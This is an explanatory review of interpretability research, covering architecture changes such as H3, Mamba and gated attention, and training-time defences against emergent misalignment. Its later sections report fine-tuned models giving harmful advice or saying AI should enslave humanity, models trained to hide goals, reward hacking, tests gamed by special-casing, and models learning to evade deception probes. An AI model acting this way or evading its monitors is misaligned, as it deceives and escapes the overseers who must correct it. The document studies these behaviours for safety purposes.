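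The absence of any confirmed fault is much weaker evidence of safety than a confirmed fault is of danger. A dangerous behaviour could depend on the unexplained part of the network, on weak activations or on an unusual combination of well-understood neurons. Explaining 97% of the neurons would therefore not make it 97% certain that the behaviour was absent. Developers could manage with a less complete explanation if they knew that the behaviour required one step they could monitor, such as a request to use a bank account, but they would then be relying partly on a barrier outside the network.

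Deliberate design also depends on knowing how a fault formed during training, and even a complete explanation of the finished model may not show this. A partial explanation could be enough if it identified the fault's cause.

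## Architecture changes that came from understanding, and the worry about faster progress

Developers have occasionally changed a network's architecture because someone worked out why it behaved as it did. These cases are a good test of Olah's hope for deliberate design. They are also why some people fear that interpretability will bring powerful AI sooner.

### Checkerboard patterns in generated images

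In the mid-2010s, images made by neural networks often had a faint checkerboard pattern, clearest in strong colours. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) traced the pattern to deconvolution, the operation these networks used to enlarge a small image. Each point in the small image contributes to a patch of the larger one. The width of the patch is the kernel size, and the distance from one patch to the next is the stride.

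Take a single row of pixels, with kernel size 3 and stride 2. The first point paints positions 0, 1 and 2, the next paints 2, 3 and 4, and the one after that paints 4, 5 and 6. Positions 2 and 4 receive two contributions, while 1, 3 and 5 receive only one. In two dimensions, the counts for the row and the column multiply:

| | Odd column | Even column |
|---|---|---|
| Odd row | 1 | 2 |
| Even row | 2 | 4 |

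If all the weights are equal, an area that should be plain comes out with some pixels four times as strong as others.

Training could in principle correct this. If the three weights are *a*, *b* and *c*, a uniform row produces *a* + *c* at the even positions and *b* at the odd ones, so weights such as 0.5, 1 and 0.5 would give a uniform result. But this balance has to hold across many channels at once, and in practice training didn't fully achieve it.

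If uneven overlap causes the pattern, the pattern should appear before any training, and Odena and colleagues found it in networks with random weights. Uneven overlap also explains why the pattern is most visible in strong colours. A network can produce an average colour with a learned constant, so deconvolution contributes most when the colour is far from average.

One fix is to choose a kernel size divisible by the stride. With kernel size 4 and stride 2, every position in a row receives two contributions. This helped, but networks could still learn uneven weights, and milder patterns remained. A better fix is to enlarge the image by copying pixels and then apply an ordinary convolution, which moves one pixel at a time. A uniform row then produces *a* + *b* + *c* everywhere, whatever the weights. When the researchers replaced every deconvolution this way, the pattern disappeared.

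Here the design clearly followed from the understanding. However, the researchers had analysed an operation that people wrote, not a mechanism that a network learned, so the case supports deliberate design more than reverse engineering. They also needed some trial and error. Copying pixels worked better than blending them smoothly, and they weren't sure why.

In the comments on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah called this the best example so far of his approach improving what models can do. He found it striking that the work helped more with getting models to do what people intended than with raising benchmark scores.

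### Induction heads, H3 and Mamba

The attention heads that complete sequences such as ABABA form during training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two heads in different layers work together to do this. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again. The earlier head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Potter" is marked with "Harry". At the second "Harry", the later head, called the induction head, finds that mark and makes the model more likely to predict "Potter" next. This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones.

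Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced the models' general ability to use earlier text to predict later text. The evidence that these heads account for most of this ability in large models is mainly correlational.

These findings were useful to researchers who wanted an alternative to attention that needed less computation. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text ten times as long needs about 100 times as many comparisons. A state-space model instead keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier text and updates it at each token, so the computation grows in proportion to the length. But state-space models were worse at language than models with attention.

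In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues looked for the reason with two small tasks based on research on induction heads. In one, the model had to recall the token that had followed a special marker. In the other, it had to remember several pairs and complete one of them. The researchers then compared larger models on ordinary text using perplexity, the exponential of the loss, where lower is better.

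| Model | Marker task (%) | Pairs task (%) | Perplexity on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – |
| S4D (state-space) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 (state-space) | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that older state-space models couldn't reliably remember what followed a particular token or compare tokens at different positions. They designed H3 to do both. One part keeps a short record of recent tokens, which lets it match a token with the one before it, much as the earlier of the two heads does. Another part stores the result for the rest of the text, and H3 compares tokens using multiplication. The design was based on the diagnosis, which also correctly implied that a model able to do the small tasks would do better on real text.

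The diagnosis may have mattered less for the best models, though. When the researchers kept two ordinary attention layers in each network, H3 reached a perplexity of 19.6 and the older design, Gated State Spaces, reached 19.8, both better than the transformer. H3's lead shrank from 3.0 points to 0.2. This fits the diagnosis, because attention layers can do the recall themselves. But someone who added two attention layers to the older design without the diagnosis would have done almost as well.

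The small tasks were also too easy. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, trained 17 models and found that H3 and similar designs still trailed attention. On average, 82% of the gap came from tokens that completed a pair seen earlier in the text, although these made up only 6.4% of all tokens. The earlier tasks had involved one recall per text, at a fixed place and from a tiny vocabulary, whereas real text requires many recalls at varying distances. Fu and colleagues had identified the right ability but tested it poorly. Arora and colleagues found the source of the gap by sorting the models' predictions, a behavioural test that doesn't require knowing about any circuit.

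Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, went further by letting the state-space model choose what to remember. In the simplest version, the model updates its summary *h* with the new input *x* like this:

*h*ₜ = (1 − *g*ₜ)*h*ₜ₋₁ + *g*ₜ*x*ₜ

The gate *g* depends on the input and lies between 0 and 1. If the summary is 5 and the input is 9, a gate of 0 leaves the summary at 5, a gate of 1 replaces it with 9, and a gate of 0.5 gives 7. Older state-space models used the same rule for every token, so they couldn't skip the irrelevant ones.

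After training on sequences of 256 tokens, Mamba completed the induction-head task perfectly on sequences of more than a million tokens. No other design worked on sequences more than twice the training length. On ordinary language benchmarks, Mamba matched transformers twice its size.

Orgad and colleagues cite this as a case of interpretability "directly influencing" an architecture. Gu and Dao's own account supports a more modest claim. They name induction heads as one of two tasks that motivated the design. The other, selective copying, adapts an older memory test so that the model must pick out certain tokens and ignore the rest. Adding the input-dependent rule to a plain state-space model raised accuracy on selective copying from 18.3% to 97.0%. Gu and Dao took the form of the gate from recurrent networks, which are much older. Research on induction heads therefore helped them decide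 what the model should be able to do, but it didn't supply the method.

### Attention sinks and gated attention

Researchers looking inside trained transformers noticed a flaw in attention. Much of it goes to tokens that carry little information, such as the first token in the text. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks.

*Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) explained why a network might learn this. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to contribute still has to attend to something. In BERT, such heads put nearly all their attention on punctuation and separator tokens and learned to take almost no information from them.

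This workaround produces extreme activations. Attention weights come from a formula called softmax, which turns scores into positive fractions. With two tokens whose scores differ by 5, the lower-scoring one gets about 0.7% of the attention, and with a difference of 10 it gets about 0.005%. It reaches zero only if the difference is infinite, so training keeps pushing the scores further apart. Large values make it hard to save memory by storing a model in 8-bit numbers, which have only 256 levels. If those levels must cover a range from 0 to 735, they are almost 3 apart, and smaller differences are lost.

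Bondarenko and colleagues therefore gave each head a gate that multiplies its output by a number between 0 and 1, so a head could contribute nothing by closing its gate. In BERT, the largest activations fell from about 735 to 39. Converting the models to 8-bit numbers raised the ordinary model's perplexity from 4.49 to about 1,294, but raised the gated model's only from 4.45 to 4.65. The researchers had diagnosed the problem before they designed the change. Their diagnosis also suggested a different formula for softmax, which worked in BERT but made a model called OPT worse, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

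Two years later, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) arrived at a similar gate mostly by search in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. The team, led by researchers at Alibaba, compared more than 30 variants, including gates at five places in the attention layer. The best one applied a separate gate to each head's output. In a model with 15 billion weights, it raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.8 to 60.8. A smaller model trained stably with the gate at a step size that made training fail without it. After the researchers extended a model's maximum text length from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, it scored 58.8 on a long-text benchmark at the new maximum, compared with 31.7 without the gate.

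Qiu and colleagues then investigated why the gate worked. One of their experiments used a gate that couldn't close below 0.5:

| Gate | Perplexity | Attention on the first token | Average largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| From 0 to 1 | 5.761 | 4.8% | 94 |
| From 0.5 to 1 | 5.900 | 45.1% | 892 |

The restricted gate left the attention sink almost unchanged but still gave nearly half of the improvement in perplexity, so removing the sink can't be the whole explanation. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the extra flexibility that any such gate gives the layer, and they have no rigorous theory of why removing sinks helps with longer texts. In their work the explanation mostly came after the improvement, although it could help later designers decide where to put a gate.

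Potts writes that sustained study of sinks and extreme activations has led to "numerous fundamental improvements". He counts this work as interpretability, even though much of it is informal analysis mixed with trial and error. Under a stricter definition, interpretability would get less credit.

### The objection that interpretability speeds up AI

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic hoped that reverse engineering neural networks would help with safety problems. Nine months after Olsson's group published its work on induction heads, Fu and colleagues used that work to build H3, a more capable architecture. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presents H3 as a real example of interpretability research speeding up AI progress, a danger that had until then been mostly theoretical.

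The objection is that interpretability may help capability more than safety. A developer benefits from a lower loss immediately, and may need only a rough idea of what a model lacks to achieve it. Ruling out deception requires understanding the network far more completely. The same research could then bring dangerous systems closer before it makes them safe. Many researchers don't see faster progress as a downside. Bondarenko and colleagues expected only good outcomes from making transformers more efficient.

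The gains so far are useful but limited. In the 15-billion-weight model, the gate lowered the loss by about 0.045. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, the same improvement without the gate would take roughly twice the computing power. In a model with 1.7 billion weights and much longer training, perplexity fell only from 6.180 to 6.130, equivalent to about 13% more computing power. Both computing estimates are approximate because the scaling law comes from different models and data. Interpretability also deserves only part of the credit for the gate. Orgad and colleagues also report that when other researchers cite interpretability papers, they seldom credit them with a change to training or architecture.

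Olah accepted that his approach would probably speed up AI. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, he thought the main question was whether designers who understand their models could beat automated methods such as neural architecture search, in which a program tries many architectures and keeps the best. If they can, AI advances faster, but the field also moves to deliberate design, which he expected to help safety considerably, and by more than the faster progress would harm it. If they can't, interpretability loses one of its benefits but doesn't speed up AI, and people can still use it to audit models.

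The later cases fit this reply only partly. Fu and colleagues reasoned from a diagnosis to a design, as Olah hoped. But a company can adopt gated attention and still choose everything else by trial and error, so some of the speed-up can happen without the change in habits that was supposed to justify it. In 2019, Olah also said he would be more cautious if interpretability already seemed to be accelerating capabilities. He expected interpretability to bring large benefits before that happened, because automated search was so far ahead. H3, Mamba and gated attention all came later, so they are a reason to revisit that judgement.

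### Whether a little understanding is worse than none

Ray Arnold worried that a little understanding may be more dangerous than none. This worry is most serious if opaque methods can never produce general intelligence, a possibility he raised himself. Hubinger replied that evolution had produced general intelligence by blind search and that opaque methods were already quite powerful, though he granted that general intelligence might be much harder to reach with them. He also argued that if developers are going to take the fastest route regardless of safety, it is better if understanding makes that route a safer one.

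Shah thought the worry about faster progress relied on too many assumptions, and steeply discounts an effect for each extra step needed to produce it. Arnold still gave the possibility a moderate probability, although he had come to see more value in developers understanding more clearly what they build.

Understanding can also improve capability directly, as when a published circuit led to H3 in one step, so counting steps doesn't settle the matter. Shah's suggestion that Arnold's view leaves no hope of solving the safety problem holds only if someone builds a dangerous system as soon as they know how. However, trial and error has already produced very capable models, so opaque methods now look unlikely to stall without help from interpretability. Partial understanding could still plausibly remove an obstacle somewhat sooner than search would have, which is a weaker version of Arnold's worry.

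### Evidence that would decide it

Interpretability gives developers more time if it brings forward reliable ways to check powerful AI by more than it brings forward powerful AI itself, and less time if it does the opposite. For example, if the checks arrive two years sooner and powerful AI arrives six months sooner, developers gain 18 months. Nobody has good estimates of either change.

To estimate how much understanding helps capability, researchers could take the architecture changes that leading developers have adopted, measure how much computing power each one saves, and ask how soon someone would have found it by search. Qiu and colleagues found gated attention by comparing variants, which suggests that search would sometimes find such changes quite soon. To estimate how much understanding helps safety, researchers could ask how often a finding about a model's internals changed a decision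 about releasing or training it, and whether a method that took less work would have led to the same decision.

Olah's reply also assumes that designers who understand their models foresee side effects better, which experiments could test directly. Two teams could plan the same change to a model, with only one having access to research on its internals, and write down before training which behaviours they expect to get worse. The objection would be stronger if the informed team predicted only the loss more accurately, but Olah would have the evidence he needs if it also predicted new dishonesty or unsafe actions. The main experiments on H3, Mamba and gated attention don't test this, because they measured perplexity, benchmark scores, stability and speed.

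Arnold's worry would become more serious if progress by trial and error slowed down and interpretability findings sped progress up again. The case for keeping those findings private would then be much stronger than it is while trial and error still works without them.

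## Using knowledge of a model's internals to shape its training

H3, Mamba and gated attention mostly made models more capable. For deliberate design to make models safer, developers would have to use knowledge of a model's internals to control which behaviours it learns from its training data. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether this is possible mainly on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow fault makes it misbehave in many other situations.

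### Misbehaviour that nobody designed

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small dataset. The dataset paired 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that contained security flaws. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them.

According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language notice of the study, the original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned version did so more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. One answer was that AI should enslave humanity, and others contained harmful or violent advice.

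Training on secure code didn't have this effect. Training on the same insecure code also didn't produce it on the standard questions when the users had asked for the code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the original researchers suspected the implied motive made the difference. A teacher's request explains the flaws, but without such a request, the most likely explanation is that the assistant is malicious.

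### OpenAI's persona features

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, reports the same effect in models trained on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

To find out why, the researchers compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and picked out the 1,000 whose activity had risen most on questions that reveal misalignment. Then they steered the original model with each one. This left ten that strongly caused misalignment when added to the original model and reduced it when subtracted from the fine-tuned ones.

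The most powerful was a "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and it also responded to jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Several of the others related to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many such characters from its pre-training text. Strengthening a malicious character makes bad advice more probable, which lowers the loss on the fine-tuning data, but it also strengthens the character's other habits.

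*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four openly available models. Steering with a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and could also return misaligned models to nearly normal behavior. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

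This explanation can help developers choose training data. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers, the toxic persona feature became clearly more active with only 5% bad data, while the models still scored 0% on tests for misalignment. The tests detected misalignment only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. A developer monitoring the feature would therefore have had a warning before the tests detected a problem.

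However, the researchers had chosen the feature because they already knew what misalignment looked like. They also tried ranking features by their activity on the fine-tuning data alone, without any questions about misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100, so someone reading the list might have noticed them. Wang and colleagues haven't shown that this method would work for a fault nobody had seen before, and they say that explaining how the features produce particular behaviours may require research on circuits.

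### Removing a concept while the model trains

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to stop a model from using an unwanted concept to fit its training data. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe how it works:

1. Researchers fine-tune a copy of the model and record how its activations differ from the original's.
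2. They break these differences into a few main directions, using a sparse autoencoder or a standard statistical method.
3. A person or another AI model reads the texts that most activate each direction and marks the directions that represent the unwanted concept.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model, removing the marked directions from its activations throughout training.
5. They stop removing them when training ends.

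If *q* is an unwanted direction of length 1, the removal replaces the activations *h* with *h* − (*q*·*h*)*q*. Suppose there are only two activations, *h* = (10, 5), and *q* = (0.6, 0.8). Then *q*·*h* is 6 + 4 = 10, so the method subtracts (6, 8) and leaves (4, −3). This has no component along *q*, because 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. The later layers receive nothing along that direction, and no gradient flows back along it. Training has to reduce the loss in some other way, ideally one that makes the model write insecure code without making it malicious in general.

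*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that concept ablation reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in the two models its inventors tested. It also notes that the method needs a sparse autoencoder for each model and people to interpret the features, and it recommends stopping training earlier as a simpler first defence. In Riché and colleagues' comparison across nine training tasks, concept ablation did worse on average than the best alternatives. But their version took its directions from different data and used an AI judge to pick them, so it wasn't an exact test of the original method.

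### Supplying the trait so that the model doesn't learn it

Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, pushes the model towards the unwanted trait during training.

The push comes from a persona vector, which researchers find in the same way as a direction for refusal. For malice, they take the difference between the model's average activations when it answers the same questions under an "evil" system prompt and under a helpful one. During fine-tuning, they add this vector, *v*, to the activations *h* at one layer, giving *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. They stop adding it when training ends.

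Suppose the model fits the training answers best when its activations reach 5 along the malice direction, and it starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights until they produced all 5. If the researchers add a vector that provides 5 during training, the weights don't need to produce any, and the activations return to 0 when the researchers remove the vector. If the vector provides only 3, the weights learn to produce the other 2, which remain in the finished model.

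*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a small Qwen model with four harmful datasets. The method reduced misaligned answers to general questions by an average of 96.6%. The model could still learn unfamiliar algebra rules and answer questions in Faroese.

The method worked much less well with reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised a model's score on maths problems from 66% to 91%. With the evil vector at strength 1, the score stayed at 66%, and at strength 5 it fell to 38%. This may be because the model learns from its own attempts, and the vector makes those attempts worse. Companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train their leading models, so this is a serious limitation.

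Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, looked for side effects that earlier studies hadn't measured. They fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) and used preventative steering to counter it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the steering left the rate of hallucination at 77%, but the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse on one benchmark fell from 72.3% to 4.4%. The vector was meant to control hallucination but affected refusals far more, partly, it seems, by undoing damage from the fine-tuning data.

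That side effect was welcome, but others weren't. When the researchers steered a Llama model against sycophancy, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, though results on a different safety benchmark improved slightly. General knowledge scores changed by at most 2.1 percentage points in any series of runs, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed these effects. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once, so the smaller changes are uncertain. Still, deliberate design requires predicting such results, and someone who knew only what each vector was supposed to do could not have predicted them.

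### Inoculation prompting

Developers can get a similar effect without looking inside the model. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training data, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that training with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment in three settings. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports a drop from about 20% to about 3% for GPT-4.1-mini.

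The reasoning is the same as for preventative steering. If the prompt already makes the bad answers likely, training does less to make the model malicious. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues (2025) stress that their method is simpler than steering because developers only need to edit prompts. Anthropic has used it when training commercial models with reinforcement learning. According to Riché and colleagues, this reduced the broad misalignment that comes from reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the grading to get a high score) by 75–90%.

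Kaczér and colleagues compared inoculation prompting with preventative steering and with a third method, which adds 5% of ordinary, harmless examples to the training data. They chose examples that misaligned models found much less likely than a well-behaved model did. These are the percentages of misaligned answers to general questions from the small Qwen model:

| Harmful training data | No defence | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompting | Selected harmless data |
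|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 1.0 | 16.5 | 0.8 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 0.2 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 1.3 |

Preventative steering clearly worked better than inoculation prompting here, although the prompt was more effective in a larger model. But the selected data did about as well as steering, didn't interfere with reinforcement learning, and required no knowledge of the model's internals. Kaczér and colleagues recommend using the selected data as the best method overall.

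However, both simpler methods may hide misalignment instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. The rate rose to 22.3% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure training examples. Kaczér and colleagues used more carefully chosen data but put their general questions in only three formats, so their results don't rule out a trigger like this.

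Inoculation prompts can become triggers too. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that made it identify as Hitler in 31% of its answers. Adding the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training mostly prevented this when the prompt was later absent. When the prompt was present, the rate was nearly 100%. The rate was also substantial with the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, because the training had tied the behaviour more to the prompt's wording than to its meaning.

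Riché and colleagues tried to avoid such triggers by replacing the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They trained the adapter to produce the unwanted trait, froze its weights and attached it to the model. They then fine-tuned the model on the real task and removed the adapter, so users could not use it as a trigger. The basic version created far fewer triggers than inoculation prompting and worked for traits that no prompt could produce, but the model also retained less of what it was supposed to learn.

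To test why it works, they also tried a random adapter of the same size. It did almost nothing, as expected if the benefit comes from supplying the trait. This is useful to a designer, but it is knowledge about how training works, not about any circuit. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applied inoculation at an earlier stage of training, which cut broad misalignment from 41% to 17% in one case. This worked about as well as ordinary inoculation prompting on unfamiliar questions but worse on familiar ones.

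### Goodfire's plan to choose what a model learns

All these methods target a trait that someone has named in advance. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Thomas McGrath of Goodfire describes the more ambitious aim of seeing what each training example would teach a model and then deciding which parts the model should learn.

His example is a text in which the model does simple maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts would improve its maths but also make it talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two effects, Goodfire takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations and measures its component along each sparse autoencoder feature. It multiplies the result by the feature's activation and averages over the text. If the pirate feature has an activation of 2 at some word and the gradient along its direction is −0.3, the product is −0.6.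 The negative sign means that strengthening the feature would lower the loss. The analysis also revealed unintended lessons, such as using more encouraging language and starting more sentences with "So".

Deleting the pirate part of the gradient doesn't work, because the data still rewards talking like a pirate and the model learns to represent it another way. McGrath says other algorithms avoid this problem by not working against what the data rewards, and he cites preventative steering and concept ablation as inspirations. Eventually, he would like an AI model with a written set of principles to review every training example and decide what the model being trained should learn from it.

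McGrath admits that a developer could deal with the pirate in other ways, such as rewriting the answers in plain English. Analysing the gradient would be more valuable if it revealed a lesson that the developer hadn't thought to look for. He also says that current techniques handle only fairly simple behaviours, that features can change their meaning during training, and that methods for interpreting gradients need to get much better. In June 2026, Goodfire published *Predictive Data Debugging*, which aims to reveal and shape, before training starts, what a model will learn.

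### Rewarding a model through a probe

Goodfire's most detailed result so far concerns hallucination. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, use web searches to check factual claims made by Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They trained probes on Gemma's activations to reproduce the verdicts. One probe finds the claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is false. If a claim looks false, the system prompts Gemma to keep, retract or correct it. Further probes estimate whether the retraction or correction dealt with the error, and their scores form the main part of the reward for reinforcement learning.

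The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of its answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections fixing errors. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no extra training, the original model reduced hallucinations by about 31%. Without the monitor, a developer should therefore expect the trained model to give a reduction closer to 10% than 58%.

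The probes' main advantage was their cost. Calculating the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything. The probes were also better than Gemma's own written judgements at choosing good corrections. The trained model made almost as many factual claims as before, so it hadn't simply become vaguer. It also did about as well as before on most standard benchmarks.

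About two-thirds of the trained model's false claims still went uncorrected, because the monitor caught only 56% of them and the model dealt properly with 58% of those. Repeated corrections occasionally made the text incoherent. Gemini provided both the training labels and the final grades, so a consistent error could look like success, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

This method uses a model's internals to change what it learns, but it is weaker evidence for mechanistic understanding. A probe only has to detect whether a claim is likely to be false, and Prasad and colleagues say the mechanisms behind the improvement are still mostly unknown.

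### Training on a tool and testing with it

The main objection to this kind of training is that it may ruin the tools developers would use to check the result. A probe for dishonesty is useful because its reading goes up when a model is dishonest. If developers reward a model for a low reading, it can get the same reward by becoming honest or by becoming dishonest in a way the probe doesn't detect.

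Suppose, as a made-up example, that 20 out of 100 models are deceptive, and a probe catches 18 of them without any false alarms. If the developers discard those 18, only 2 of the remaining 82 are deceptive, or about 2.4%. Suppose instead that they train the 18 against the probe until all of them pass, and that half stop being deceptive while the other half learn to evade the probe. All 100 models now pass, and 11 of them are deceptive. Training has reduced deception from 20% to 11%, but the developers can no longer use the probe to find the deceptive models.

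McGrath agrees that the naive approach fails, because if the gradient flows through the probe into the model's own activations, the model learns to fool the probe. Goodfire's hallucination project therefore ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's corrections. Training could change the activations that the probes measured only by changing the text. The model could still learn to write corrections that score well on the probes without being good, but this is harder than adjusting a few activations directly.

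After training, the reward probes worked about equally well for judging corrections, whether they used the frozen copy's activations or the trained model's. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the behaviour was easier than evading the probes in this case, but warn that more training might change this. Hallucination may also be a relatively easy case, since the researchers could check the facts independently with a web search, which wouldn't work for a model's hidden intentions.

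Critics of Goodfire's plan also see an advantage in the guess-and-check cycle that McGrath wants to replace. As long as training rewards only outputs, nothing directly pushes the internals to look good, so they can provide independent evidence. But if developers scan a model, retrain it and scan it again until it passes, as Amodei proposes, they are also selecting for models that pass. This selection is much weaker than it would be if they used the scanner as a reward millions of times.

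McGrath proposes training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. Developers have to run the training tools constantly, so they need ones that use little compute, such as sparse autoencoders. A final test happens once, so it can use slow, thorough methods, such as models that answer questions about activations, or AI agents that investigate for a long time.

In the example above, a separate tool that independently caught 90% of the deceptive models would miss about 1.1 of the 11, so 1.2% of the models that passed would be deceptive. But if the 9 that had learned to hide did so in a way that defeats both tools, the separate tool would catch only 1.8 of the other 2, and that figure would be about 9%.

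McGrath recognises this weak point. The most successful tools so far all break activations into sparse sets of features, so they share an assumption about how models represent things. A model that learned to avoid one tool by representing something differently might avoid them all. He has more confidence in tools that make fewer such assumptions, but he calls every solution to the problem hypothetical and says developers would have to test them extensively before using them on a leading model. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, he and his colleague Dan Balsam acknowledged that the techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on leading models yet, but argued that AI is advancing too quickly for researchers to neglect any possible way of controlling it.

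Researchers could measure how much two tools overlap by planting a fault in a small model and training the model against one tool until that tool no longer detects the fault. They would then confirm from the model's behaviour that the fault is still there, and test whether the other tool detects it.

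## How much safety research should go to interpretability

People who argue for interpretability may be claiming that it is useful, that AI can't be made safe without it, or that the next researcher or dollar would do more good there than anywhere else. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 exposed misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, so interpretability was useful in that case. But a realistic enough test might have exposed the same misbehaviour, so the case doesn't show that interpretability was necessary. Even if interpretability is necessary, it may already have enough people, in which case the next researcher would do more good elsewhere.

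Charbel-Raphaël's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) called for AI that is "safe, by design". Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied that the way to get safety by design is to understand what is going on inside the networks, which comes close to claiming that this understanding is necessary. Charbel-Raphaël thinks that enough coordination between companies and governments would keep people safe, but that no amount of interpretability would do so by itself, because even a complete explanation of a dangerous model wouldn't stop a company from releasing it.

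To prove that interpretability is necessary, someone would have to show that every alternative fails. It is easier to test whether interpretability is useful, by giving some investigators access to a model's internals and seeing whether they do better than investigators without access.

### Finding hidden behaviour with and without the internals

Marks and colleagues organised a game in 2025 in which four teams looked for the hidden goal of a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward system. Three teams found it, using sparse autoencoders, behavioural attacks and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it failed. The successful teams had the training data as well as the model's internals, so the result doesn't show how much access to the internals contributed.

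Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the comparison on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool.

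With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which doesn't use the internals, raised this to 58.0%. It has a second AI model write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continues as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The tools that used the internals did worse. On the easiest models to investigate, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, while the best tool that didn't use the internals reached 86.6%. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points. Steering the models towards honesty was harmful overall, partly because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

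The agent was partly at fault. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have followed up on those features.

All these behaviours were planted, which may make tools that read activations look better than they are. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied faults that models already had. For example, Gemma 3 27B gave the output range of a short function as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11 because the inputs were named "max" and "min". It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

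Karvonen and colleagues collected many experiments like this one and asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict the results. They gave Opus the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked how likely the change was to alter the behaviour. In some conditions, Opus could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle (a model that answers questions about activations). None of these tools improved its predictions. They didn't improve predictions by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either.

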